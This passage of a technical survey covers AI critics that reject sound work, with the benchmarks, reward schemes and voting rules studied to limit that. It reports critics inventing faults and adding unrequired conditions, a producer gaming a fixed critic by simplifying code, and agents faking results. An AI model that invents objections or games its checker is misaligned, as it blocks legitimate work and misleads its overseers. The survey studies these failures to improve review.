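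Farrag ran the filter on newer critics, which had rejected Python programs labeled correct 195 times. It reversed 62 of these rejections, 39 because the original program and the fix gave the same outputs and 23 because the fix failed where the original didn't. This lowered false rejection from 12.5% to 8.6%, while false acceptance rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The filter did about as well with only the examples printed in the requirement as with the benchmark's hidden tests, which makes it more practical because developers often have a few examples but no complete set of tests.

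Many of the rejections that the filter kept turned out to be right. In 82 cases the two versions gave different outputs, and Farrag checked whether the requirement allowed the input that caused the difference. It did in 64 cases. The critic's fix gave the right output in 57 of these, and the supposedly correct program did in 2. Most of the inputs were kinds that the requirement's examples didn't cover, such as negative numbers, accented text or lists with repeated values.

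The same corrections to the labels make the filter's 62 reversals look less impressive. Only 58 of the 195 rejections concerned programs that Farrag's later checks had not shown to be defective, and the filter reversed 30 of them. The other 32 reversals let defective programs through, and the filter also reversed 11 correct rejections of deliberately buggy programs. By this count, it reversed 30 false rejections and 43 correct ones. Some of the defects appear only on extreme inputs that a developer may not care about. The 11 would shrink if fewer of the incoming programs were deliberately buggy, but the 32 would not, because they came from programs that everyone had assumed were correct.

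The rule that a failing fix clears the original is a weakness, because a critic can be right that a program is broken and still write a bad repair. Farrag also tried the filter without this rule, reversing a rejection only when the original and the fix behaved identically. False rejection then fell to 10.0% instead of 8.6%. A developer who worries about missed bugs may prefer this stricter filter, although identical outputs on a few inputs don't rule out a defect that both programs share.

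A more direct test would run the original function on the critic's failing case. This would expose a false claim about what the function returns, whatever the fix does. Even if the critic is right that N = −3 returns 0, whether 0 is wrong depends only on the requirement, so the test should check both the critic's prediction and the requirement it cited.

### Having another agent audit the review

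Running code can't settle some objections, such as a claim that a change belongs in a different part of the program. Another agent can examine these before the producer acts on them. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a protocol in which a reviewer examines the code and a second agent, here called the auditor, examines the review. Unlike the skill of the same name, the protocol has no quota, so the reviewer can approve clean code.

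The auditor asks whether each reported problem is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer answers, and the two continue until they agree or reach five rounds. No agent edits the code during this exchange, so an objection that the auditor refutes never reaches the producer. If the first review finds nothing wrong and the auditor agrees, the system accepts the code. Otherwise the producer revises it and the process starts again.

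Qiu and Gill first tested this on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No review | 77% |
| One reviewer | 77% |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% |
| Three reviewers and a fourth agent that combines their reports | 82% |
| One reviewer and one auditor | 87% |

The auditor seems to have helped more than extra reviewers, but its five-point lead over the larger team is only about five problems and could be chance. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the protocol solved 75.2%, compared with 71.6% without review. It solved 18 more issues but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Neither test measured how often the reviewer objected to sound code, so the gains may not come from better auditing of objections.

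The protocol did badly when Qiu and Gill evaluated the reviews it produced. They had it review 100 real code changes, and a model compared its comments with those of the original human reviewers. The score, F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the human reviewers' concerns and adds few others. The protocol scored 0.457, below the 0.495 of a single reviewer. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug and a few tentative worries. The auditor agreed with all of them and added another speculative bug, and the judge classed three of the five comments as fabricated. In another case, the auditor found a real bug but dropped it when the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code.

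Both failures came from agents agreeing without evidence, so Qiu and Gill changed how the agents could disagree. The auditor could now accept the review, cite code that contradicts an objection, or state a doubt without such code. If the auditor stated a doubt, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the bug, and keep or drop the objection accordingly. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods they tested. They tested the new method on the same 100 changes where they had found the two failures, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new code. The measure can also penalize a valid objection that the human reviewer didn't think of.

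An auditor that checks only whether an objection is plausible can still accept an irrelevant one. One SWE-bench task required a new option for writing a table to a file. Without review, the agent wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. With review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the auditor didn't dismiss this as outside the task. The producer then added a reading function and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed. This run used the original protocol, but the later rules might not have helped, because they require evidence from the code but not a link to a task requirement. The auditor should also have to identify which requirement the objection concerns.

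In another task, the auditor prevented an incomplete repair. Clearing a chart in Matplotlib, a plotting library, also erased the settings that hid some of its labels. The agent without review restored the settings afterwards, and its patch failed the hidden tests. The reviewer made a similar mistake at first, but the auditor caught it, and the producer removed the step that erased the settings. This second patch passed and was about half as long.

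### When the check itself is too strict

A critic can also write a program to check the work and reject whatever fails. The program may contain requirements that the critic invented, even though it looks more objective than a written opinion. *VerifierBench* measures how often this happens. An agent receives a task and its environment, but no reference solution, and writes a program that should accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The benchmark then runs the program on hidden solutions. Its 222 tasks have 1,566 valid solutions and 3,427 invalid ones, including deliberate attempts to cheat.

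The programs from 19 models accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions, averaged over tasks, and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. GPT-6-astra had the best overall score, accepting 67% of valid solutions and rejecting 95% of invalid ones. The programs explicitly rejected most of the valid solutions they didn't accept. The rest got no verdict because a program crashed or ran out of time. The programs did best at checking lists of tool calls, accepting 79% of valid solutions on average, compared with 40% for code changes and 28% for tasks that depend on the state of an environment, such as a shop's order records.

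The researchers then examined 16 programs written by GPT-6-astra that had rejected valid solutions, and traced the rejections to conditions that weren't in the tasks. They chose these programs for having failed, so the counts show what went wrong but not how common each mistake is.

| Unjustified condition | Example | Programs | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only certain forms of a value | Accepted only standard currency codes | 5 | 35 |
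| No tool calls by the user | Rejected calls that the user was allowed to make | 3 | 27 |
| An incomplete list of words | Did not count headphones as an office item | 3 | 27 |
| Only certain tools | Left out a permitted search of past disputes | 2 | 18 |
| Only certain files | Rejected repairs to any file named `__init__.py` | 3 | 12 |

The agents could test their programs before submitting them, but they didn't find these mistakes. For eight of the 16 programs, they tried only valid solutions that satisfied the unjustified condition. One agent working on Django tested its program with a repair to `query.py`, and the program accepted it. All four of the benchmark's valid solutions edited an `__init__.py` file, and the program rejected them without running them. Testing more repairs to `query.py` would not have exposed the problem. Testing more invalid solutions would not have helped either,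 because the program would reject them whether or not the condition was justified.

For the other eight programs, the agents never saw a valid solution pass. They submitted the programs anyway and acknowledged in their final messages that testing was incomplete. Some had used all 20 of their allowed runs in the environment. In one harness, GPT-6-astra reached this limit on 77 of 127 tasks at high effort, compared with 4 at low effort. On 30 of 32 customer-service tasks, it used all its runs before it first wrote the program. A developer should therefore reserve some runs for testing the finished check.

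### One permitted format out of several

A task in *VerifierBench* about canceling five bookings shows how a small extra condition can make a check useless. The checking program received each solution both as a structured list of tool calls and as the agent's raw text. In the valid solutions, this text looked like a Python call, with arguments such as `bookingId='R123'`. The task didn't require JSON, a common format for structured data that would write the same argument as `"bookingId": "R123"`.

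GPT-5.6-sol wrote two programs for this task, each in a different harness. Both checked the structured calls, but one also tried to parse the raw text as JSON and rejected the solution if parsing failed.

| | Raw text must be JSON | Structured calls are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Valid solutions accepted | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Invalid solutions rejected | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Both programs had a catch rate of 100%, so a developer who tested them only on bad solutions would think they were equally good. But the first had a false-rejection rate of 100%, and its JSON requirement caught no error that the second program missed. The first program's author had tested it on a valid solution but left out the raw text, so the JSON parsing step never ran. The second program's test failed to run at all, but the program worked because it didn't have the JSON requirement.

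To find such a mistake, a developer can take a solution that passes and change one thing the task allows to vary. Here, the developer could keep the same five cancellations and write the raw text in another format. If the check rejects the changed solution, the developer should look for a requirement that justifies the rejection and, if there isn't one, remove the condition that caused it. *VerifierBench* suggests such tests but doesn't measure how well they work.

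Removing an unjustified condition can leave a check just as strict about real defects. In the Django task, another program written by GPT-6-astra protected the test files but allowed repairs to any ordinary source file, then ran the code to see whether it worked. It accepted all four valid solutions and rejected all ten invalid ones.

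## Training a critic without rewarding invented faults

Testing every objection takes time and computing power, so it helps if the critic raises fewer false ones. A developer can train it to do this with reinforcement learning. The critic reviews many pieces of work, a person or program scores each review, and training makes high-scoring kinds of review more likely. If reviews with invented faults can score well, the critic will learn to invent faults.

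### Putting a price on false objections

Suppose a critic earns 1 point for an objection that turns out to be right, loses k points for one that turns out to be wrong, and gets nothing for staying silent. If an objection has a probability p of being right, making it earns an average of

p − k(1 − p).

The critic should object when this is above zero. Multiplying out gives p + kp > k, so the condition is

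p > k/(1 + k).

| k | Object when the chance of being right is above | Average reward for an objection with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

With k = 0, a wrong objection carries no penalty, so a critic that estimates a 2% chance of a bug should report one. If training also rewards wrong objections, the critic does best by objecting to everything, however unlikely a bug is.

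k should equal the harm of a false rejection divided by the harm of a false acceptance, which makes k/(1 + k) equal to the cost-based rejection threshold. If a missed bug wastes nine hours and a false rejection wastes one, k should be 1/9. A penalty of 3 is right only if a false rejection does three times as much harm as a missed bug.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same arithmetic for tests that models take. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above t, the test deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and gives nothing for "I don't know". But training with a fixed deduction teaches the model only one threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training a model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. That model was answering questions, but similar training might let one critic be strict about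 a live database and lenient about a research notebook.

### What critics learn from different payments

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how the size of the reward changes a critic's behavior. Two small models reviewed short Python programs, half of them buggy. A model earned a fixed amount b for calling a program correct, whether or not it was. If it called the program buggy, it had to give an input on which the program failed. It earned a larger amount r if the program did fail on that input and nothing if it didn't. Compared with approving the program, a successful objection gained r − b and a failed one lost b, which is equivalent to k = b/(r − b).

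Before this training, about 70% of the models' objections to buggy programs included an input that exposed the bug. The first column of the table uses that rate to calculate the average reward for objecting to a buggy program.

| Average payment for objecting to a buggy program | Equivalent k | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95b | about 3 | The models called at most 3% of buggy programs buggy. |
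| 2b | about 0.6 | They called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, compared with 80% and 74% before. |
| 3b | about 0.3 | They called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. |

Critics almost never objected when the reward for objecting was too small, and they rejected about half of the sound programs when it was too large. A critic that can't tell sound programs from buggy ones shows why. If it objects to everything, it earns the average reward for objecting on only half the programs, or 1.5b per program in the last row. If it approves everything, it earns b per program. The two strategies earn the same when the reward for objecting is 2b, and in Bottman and Oblomkov's measurements, false rejections began to rise sharply at about 2.2b.

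Such a weak critic would be right to reject everything if half of the work were buggy and a missed bug were three times as harmful as a false rejection. That policy would be wrong if only a tenth of the work were buggy, so the developer should train the critic on a realistic mix of sound and buggy work.

In one training run, Bottman and Oblomkov left out correct programs altogether. Before training, the critic accepted 80% of the correct programs in a separate test set as correct, but after 30 training steps it accepted none of them.

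A harsh penalty can also stop a critic from objecting before it has learned to make good objections. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving large rewards for confirmed objections at first, then reducing the reward once more objections are confirmed. They tested this on logic puzzles where the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from given rules. Three runs began with a phase that rewarded only answers with a valid proof, then switched to a low reward. By the end, the model recognized 78–82% of the conclusions that didn't follow, compared with 20–47% in runs that started with the low reward. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each result in the table comes from one run per model, so the exact reward sizes are unlikely to carry over to larger critics.

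### CriticGPT and human judgments

A program can confirm an objection by running a failing input, but many objections need a person to judge them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI used such judgments to train CriticGPT. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic would miss at least once in three attempts.

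Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each critique's overall quality and whether it found the inserted bug, missed anything serious, included a nitpick or claimed a fake problem. A second model learned to predict the overall ratings, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to score well with that model. This scheme had no fixed k. An invented bug reduced the critic's score by however much it lowered the contractor's opinion of the whole critique, so a critique with one real bug and one invented one could still win.

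Inserting bugs made the ratings more consistent, because contractors agreed more often about a critique when they knew of a bug it should find. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests. But the inserted bugs differed from the mistakes that models naturally make, and CriticGPT had less practice with sound code because most of its training examples contained a known bug.

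On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It invented bugs and raised nitpicks less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people did, and McAleese and colleagues call its rate "quite high".

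One CriticGPT review shows both kinds of criticism. The task was to open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`, and the code checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a path in a different folder, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass this check. It also complained that the code opened files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything else.

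OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had rated flawless, and asked people to review those where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT was useful for finding overlooked faults, but about three-quarters of its reports were false, minor or unconvincing to the reviewers. If each report had blocked an answer, most of the blocked answers would probably have been acceptable.

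A search method let OpenAI adjust the critic's thoroughness without retraining it. The method forced CriticGPT to quote a passage of code and comment on it, kept the most promising drafts and repeated the process. From 28 resulting critiques, it chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique has two comments and a predicted rating of 1.0, and another has five comments and a rating of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one does, 1.9 to 1.6. OpenAI tried four bonus sizes, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five comments. Longer critiques found more of the real problems but also made more false claims. People who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it struck a better balance between the two than CriticGPT did alone,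 partly because they often deleted its comments.

### Right verdicts for invented reasons

Scoring only the critic's verdict takes less work. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a critic for coding agents that earns +1 if its verdict agrees with the tests and −1 if it doesn't. This penalizes false rejections, and the critic does best by rejecting work when it thinks failure is more likely than not. But the reward doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. Suppose the same rule were used to train a proof critic, and a proof divided by zero in step 4. A critic that rejected the proof for a nonexistent mistake in step 2 would earn as much as one that found the division by zero. The producer might then rewrite a sound step and leave the real error in place.

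Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, recognized this danger when they trained a model to grade proofs. Their verifier summarizes a proof's faults and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs for training. If a mathematician gave a proof the score s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier earned

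R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Giving a score of 0 to a perfect proof therefore earned nothing, but the verifier could earn full marks on a flawed proof while describing faults that weren't there. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's reviews as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It judged whether the reported faults were real and whether they justified the score. The new reward was

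R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the review follows the required format and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the review. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score with an entirely invented reason now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. An accurate description of a fault also earns nothing if the score is as wrong as possible.

The average quality of the verifier's reviews, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained equally accurate. A developer who measured only score accuracy would have missed both the problem and the improvement. But the verifier was trained to raise the meta-verifier's grades, so part of the gain could come from reviews that earn higher grades without being more truthful. Grades from mathematicians who had no part in the training would be better evidence.

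Shao and colleagues later used the two models to label new proofs for training. The verifier reviewed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every review that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it upheld no reported fault in any review, the proof received a 1. The remaining proofs were sent to a mathematician or discarded. This procedure replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments in spot checks. It should prevent a single invented fault from causing a sound proof to be labeled defective, though a mistake that both models tend to make could still produce a wrong label.

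Even a perfect meta-verifier enforces whatever rules the developer gives it. In this case, a proof that cited a published result without proving it could not receive full marks. That rule may suit a mathematics contest, but a critic trained on it would reject many sound research papers.

### An adversarial critic with an outside check

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a producer and a critic against each other. For each piece of work, the critic has to name one likely failure, such as a false claim in a biography or an input on which a program gives the wrong result. An external check then decides whether the failure is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the producer 0. Otherwise, the scores are reversed.

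In the terms used above, k is zero and the critic can't stay silent, so it objects to everything. This does little harm during training because the producer loses reward only when the external check confirms the objection. The critic learns where a failure is most likely but not how likely it is, so a developer shouldn't let it block work without the external check. In the biography experiment, about 60% of the facts the critic challenged in the last round were true.

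Having the critic name one likely failure greatly reduces the number of checks needed. When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, training with RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% and used 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used 439,000. The biographies written after RLAC training contained slightly more correct facts than before, so the producer hadn't raised its score just by writing less.

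The method depends on the external check being right. When Wu and colleagues replaced the check's decisions with random ones for the smaller Qwen3-4B, the share of correct facts fell from 61.9% to 60.7%. Normal training raised it to 81.7%.

Wu and colleagues also tried keeping the critic fixed while the producer trained. In programming, the share of the fixed critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. The share stayed above 39% when the critic kept training. Some decline is natural as a producer improves, but they found that the producer was also avoiding the fixed critic's tests by simplifying its programs instead of repairing them. The producer's HumanEval score rose by 0.6 points with the fixed critic and by 1.8 points when the critic kept training.

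### Explicit penalties in recent critics

Several research groups in 2026 directly penalized false objections. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write both a patch and a test for it. The test acts as the critic and rejects a patch if any assertion fails. During training, the system collected faulty versions of the patch and rewarded the test for each one it caught, with a bonus for catching them all. The penalty was 0.5 points for accepting a wrong patch and 0.25 for rejecting a correct one.

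By themselves, these penalties favor rejection when the chance of a defect is above 0.25/(0.5 + 0.25), or one in three. The rewards for catching faulty versions push the model to reject at even lower probabilities. Even so, training made the model better at both accepting correct patches and rejecting incorrect ones in a fixed set.

| Training | Catch rate | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 32% |
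| Imitating selected examples | 73% | 28% |
| Then rewarding only correct patches | 78% | 26% |
| Then using the full reward | 87% | 20% |

The last two rows each continue from the second row in a different way. The full reward changed several things at once, so the table doesn't show how much the penalty for false rejection contributed.

In a separate, more informative experiment, Mohsin and colleagues penalized each assertion that rejected a correct patch. The full reward had given extra credit to assertions that caught faults, but had no such penalty. After training, the median test had 11 assertions, so one unjustified assertion could block a good patch while the others earned credit. With the penalty, the test accepted 84% of correct alternative patches instead of 78%. It also became better at judging patches from other models, so the extra acceptances didn't come from general leniency.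 A developer could likewise penalize a critic for each false objection in a review, even if the review's overall verdict is right.

The test still rejected only 74% of natural failures from other models, compared with 91% of artificial faulty patches made with familiar kinds of changes. CriticGPT's developers had worried about the same gap between inserted and natural bugs.

*ProCrit* (2026) describes a critic that scores attempts to recognize sarcasm in posts with images. For a score s between 0 and 1, the critic earns 1 − s when the attempt is wrong and loses 1 − s when it is right. A low score is in effect an objection, so this is the simple reward with k = 1. It also encourages extreme scores. A critic that estimates a 60% chance of an error earns an average of 0.2 × (1 − s), which is highest when s = 0. The score therefore shows which side of 50% the critic's estimate falls on, but not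 how far. A developer who wants to set the threshold in ordinary code needs a different reward, one that is highest on average when the critic reports its actual probability estimate.

ProCrit also gives no credit for feedback that doesn't improve the answer. *ReCrit* (2026) describes a reward based entirely on what happens to a solution after criticism.

| Solution before criticism | Correct afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
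|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | +1.0 | −0.1 |

Repairing a wrong solution scores 1.1 points more than leaving it wrong, while breaking a correct one scores 1.6 points less than leaving it alone. If revision is as likely to repair a wrong solution as to break a correct one, it raises the expected reward only when the chance that the solution is wrong is above 1.6/2.7, or about 59%. The reward penalizes a false objection only if the revision breaks a correct solution. If a separate producer ignored bad advice during training, the critic could keep giving such advice and later mislead a producer more likely to follow it.

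Penalties are less precise when they don't depend on whether an objection is true. *Sphinx* (2026) rewards a code reviewer for covering a checklist of expected points. Because longer reviews tend to cover more points, the reward includes a penalty for excess length. This discourages padding, but it penalizes a true remark as much as an equally long invented one. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) penalizes invented faults more directly. It describes a judge model that looks for violations of set rules in a coding agent's work. The judge's reward increases with the share of real violations it finds and decreases if it reports too many false ones, with human annotations used to tell them apart.

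### Strict in training, milder in use

The critics discussed so far are meant for people or agents to use directly. A critic can also score a producer's work during the producer's training. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI tolerate more false alarms from a critic in this role than from a deployed reviewer. They treat the two as separate models and warn that using one for both jobs "risks failure in both".

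A simple calculation supports this tolerance when the false alarms are random. If a producer earns 1 for accepted work and 0 for rejected work, correct work earns 1 − f on average and wrong work earns 1 − c, where f is the checker's false-rejection rate and c is its catch rate. Correct work therefore has an average advantage of c − f. This advantage is 0.55 both for a strict checker with c = 95% and f = 40% and for a lenient one with c = 60% and f = 5%. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 result by Rad and colleagues that random errors reverse learning only if the checker accepts wrong work more often than correct work.

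Strictness still has a drawback when correct answers are rare. Suppose a producer makes eight attempts at a hard problem and one succeeds. The strict checker has a 40% chance of rejecting that success. If it does, the producer learns nothing useful from the problem. The lenient checker would reject the success only 5% of the time, but it would probably also reward several of the failures.

False alarms are more dangerous when they follow a pattern, because the producer can learn it. If a checker rejects every function that doesn't test for negative numbers, the producer will add that test even where negative numbers can't occur. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a producer may learn "overly cautious or stylised outputs". The fixed critic in Wu and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect, teaching Qwen3-4B to say less. The average number of correct facts in its biographies fell from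 19.6 before training to 17.8, whereas with a critic that kept training it rose to 21.6. The share of facts that were correct was slightly higher with the fixed critic, at 82.5% compared with 81.7%.

A lenient checker can also repeat its mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied test suites that reward the same wrong programs every time they appear. About 48% of the wrongly rewarded programs audited contained verified bugs. The errors inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but Zhang found no corresponding effect on new problems. Rewarding some wrong work may therefore do less harm than a developer would expect, which weakens the case for accepting many false alarms to prevent it.

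OpenAI's distinction is sound as long as the developer looks at both how much good work the training checker rejects and which good work it rejects. Retraining the checker as the producer changes also helps. Shao and colleagues did this with their proof verifier, then had mathematicians grade the producer's best proofs. Those proofs earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, so the producer had learned to do more than satisfy its verifier.

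To detect whether a producer is learning to evade its reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues compare how often the reviewer finds useful problems in Codex's code and in people's code. They report that it is similarly effective on both. A sharp drop in that rate for Codex's code could indicate hidden bugs, but the comparison would probably miss excessive caution, since needlessly defensive code may give the reviewer little to object to. To detect that, a developer could give the producer the same simple tasks before and after training and count the checks and restrictions that the tasks don't require.

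## Combining verdicts and ending the revision loop

Even a well-trained critic will reject some sound work. Adding critics can reduce or increase these errors, depending on how the system combines their verdicts. The developer also has to decide what happens after a rejection, because the producer may damage sound work to satisfy a false objection, or keep revising for hours without getting closer to acceptance.

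### What voting does to the two errors

Suppose three critics review the same work independently, each with a 90% catch rate and a 15% false-rejection rate. Under the strictest rule, work passes only if every critic approves it. The panel then passes sound work with a probability of 0.85³, or 61%, and blocks the other 39%. A panel of eight such critics would block 73% of sound work.

Majority rule is much milder, because at least two critics have to make the same mistake before the panel blocks sound work. The probability of that is

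3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 6%.

The mildest rule blocks a piece of work only if all three critics reject it. The last two columns of the table show what each rule would do with 100 pieces of work, 10 of them defective.

| Rule | False rejection | Catch rate | Sound pieces blocked | Defective pieces passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 15% | 90% | 13.5 | 1.0 |
| Any of three can block | 38.6% | 99.9% | 34.7 | 0.01 |
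| Majority of three | 6.1% | 97.2% | 5.5 | 0.28 |
| All three must reject | 0.3% | 72.9% | 0.3 | 2.71 |

A majority vote of three critics makes fewer errors of both kinds than one critic. Letting any one critic veto a piece stops 0.27 more defective pieces per hundred than a majority vote does, but also blocks 29 more sound ones, so it is better only if a missed defect does more than about 108 times as much harm as a false rejection. Requiring all three to reject is better than a majority vote only if a missed defect does less than about twice as much harm. In the earlier patch example, a missed defect does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, so the developer should choose the majority vote.

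"Unanimity" can describe either the strictest rule or the mildest, so a developer has to specify whether approval or rejection must be unanimous.

### When critics make the same mistakes

The table's figures hold only if the critics err independently. Suppose instead that the three critics always return the same verdict on half of the pieces and judge the other half independently. Giving each critic a veto then blocks 27% of sound work instead of 39%, while requiring a majority to reject blocks 11% instead of 6%. If the critics always agree, every rule gives the same result as a single critic, and the developer pays for two reviews that add nothing. Shared errors therefore reduce both the harm of a veto and the benefit of a majority rule.

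Farrag's six critics came from six companies, yet their rejections overlapped heavily. When they had to explain and fix defects, each rejected between 5% and 27% of the programs labeled correct. If they had chosen independently, about two-thirds of those programs would have drawn at least one rejection, but only 135 of 424 (32%) did. Much of the overlap came from critics correctly rejecting the same programs, since later checks found defects in 77 of the 135.

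Asking the same critic again adds even less independent information. Farrag had second reviews for 167 rejections of programs labeled correct, and only 28 changed to acceptances. If the errors were independent, most would have changed, because these critics accepted about 85% of programs labeled correct. Some of the repeated rejections were again justified, but a critic that misreads a program will often misread it the same way on a second review.

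Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested larger panels on work with no clear right answer. Eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did, but all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Together, the eight reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

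A standard formula shows why extra reviewers add so little when their errors are correlated. If n equally accurate reviewers have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With ρ = 0.3, eight reviewers are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 3.3.

Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including using more varied models, instructing the models not to conform, and pointing out weaknesses they had missed. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. Choosing critics from different companies is still sensible, but a developer shouldn't count each one as a separate opinion.

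The study used human judgments as its standard, and these can also be wrong. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out that the main measure of missed weaknesses gives no credit for problems that only the models noticed. The result also shows only what the models overlooked together, not how often they would agree on a false objection.

### Graded votes and a separate decider

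A yes-or-no vote gives a vague doubt the same weight as a definite error. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, a system whose agents write and run simulations of how atoms move. Two critics review each step, and each chooses one of four votes: Pass, Concern for a possible problem, Reject for a definite error, or Malicious if an agent made up results knowing that it had failed.

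A single Malicious vote fails the step. A single Reject vote, which marks a definite error, sends it back for revision. Concern votes, which mark possible errors, send it back only if they make up more than half of the total, so with two critics, both must vote Concern.

Suppose each critic independently votes Reject on 5% of sound work and Concern on another 10%. The committee would send back 11% of sound work, compared with 28% if every Concern counted as a veto. This benefit depends on accurate labels, because a critic that labels every doubt a definite error can still block work over any doubt.

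The committee helped most with mistakes that don't stop a simulation from running. In one task, an agent had to write a script for measuring how well a material conducts heat. It often left out a required option, so the simulation finished but gave a plausible, wrong number. The critics found the omission by comparing the script with the software's documentation, and the share of correct scripts rose from 72% to 95%. On a harder task, depositing copper on a surface, the share rose from 19% to 34%.

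Park and colleagues compared the committee with a system with no critic, so these gains don't show whether graded votes work better than simple ones or whether two critics work better than one. Both critics ran on GPT-5 and probably shared many mistakes. The script tests also allowed up to ten retries, so the system could replace a sound script that the committee had rejected, and the final share of correct scripts wouldn't reveal the wasted work.

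A separate decider can read the objections and judge them instead of counting votes. *SciDER* (2026) describes this arrangement for agents that carry out data-driven research. A critic recommends passing or revising the work, and a human expert makes the decision. If no expert is available, an approval agent checks the critic's claims against the files. Under this arrangement, one confirmed objection can block work that two other critics approved, while unsupported objections need not block anything, even if there are three of them.

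The decider has to look at the work as well as the reviews. Wei and colleagues gave nine AI deciders the reviews of each paper and asked whether the conference should accept it. According to Newsroom America, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human ones. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a rejected paper after reading the AI reviews, but most recommended rejecting it after reading the human ones. This comparison favors the human reviews because the conferences had used them to reach their decisions.

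Deciders may also disagree about whether an objection is real. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had three models judge the objections that AI reviewers raised against papers without planted errors. The correlation between any two judges was only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 when they judged whether a review mentioned a known, planted error. When there is nothing definite to check against, the decision may depend heavily on which model makes it.

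### A panel that could not approve anything

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built a panel whose voting rule and error handling were each reasonable but together made approval almost impossible. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system of the same name that searches for proofs. The researchers gave it an open problem about two parties who exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. Mathematicians know that the largest share of bits the adversary can erase without destroying the message is between 3/5 and 2/3, but not the exact value.

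No program could check the proofs, so GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed every attempt presented as complete, and all three had to approve it. The system was fail-closed, meaning it recorded a crash or an unreadable answer as a refusal to approve.

Three runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. Twelve attempts reached the panel, which approved none. In ten cases, the Claude reviewer gave no judgment, eight times because the system could not read a verdict from its output and twice because the connection to the model failed. Even a perfect proof would have failed in those cases. The operators saw no warning because the record looked the same as a unanimous rejection.

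By chance, the missing verdicts did not change any outcome. All ten were Claude's, and only Gemini approved any attempts, so the GPT reviewer must have rejected all twelve on their merits. The fault would have affected a result only when a correct proof arrived, which makes this kind of error hard to notice.

Disagreement within the panel did keep the system from announcing three unsupported solutions. Gemini approved three attempts that claimed the answer was exactly 2/3, with praise such as "mathematically rigorous, complete, and elegantly resolves the open problem", but GPT rejected all three. No expert has examined the attempts, so they have not been proven wrong.

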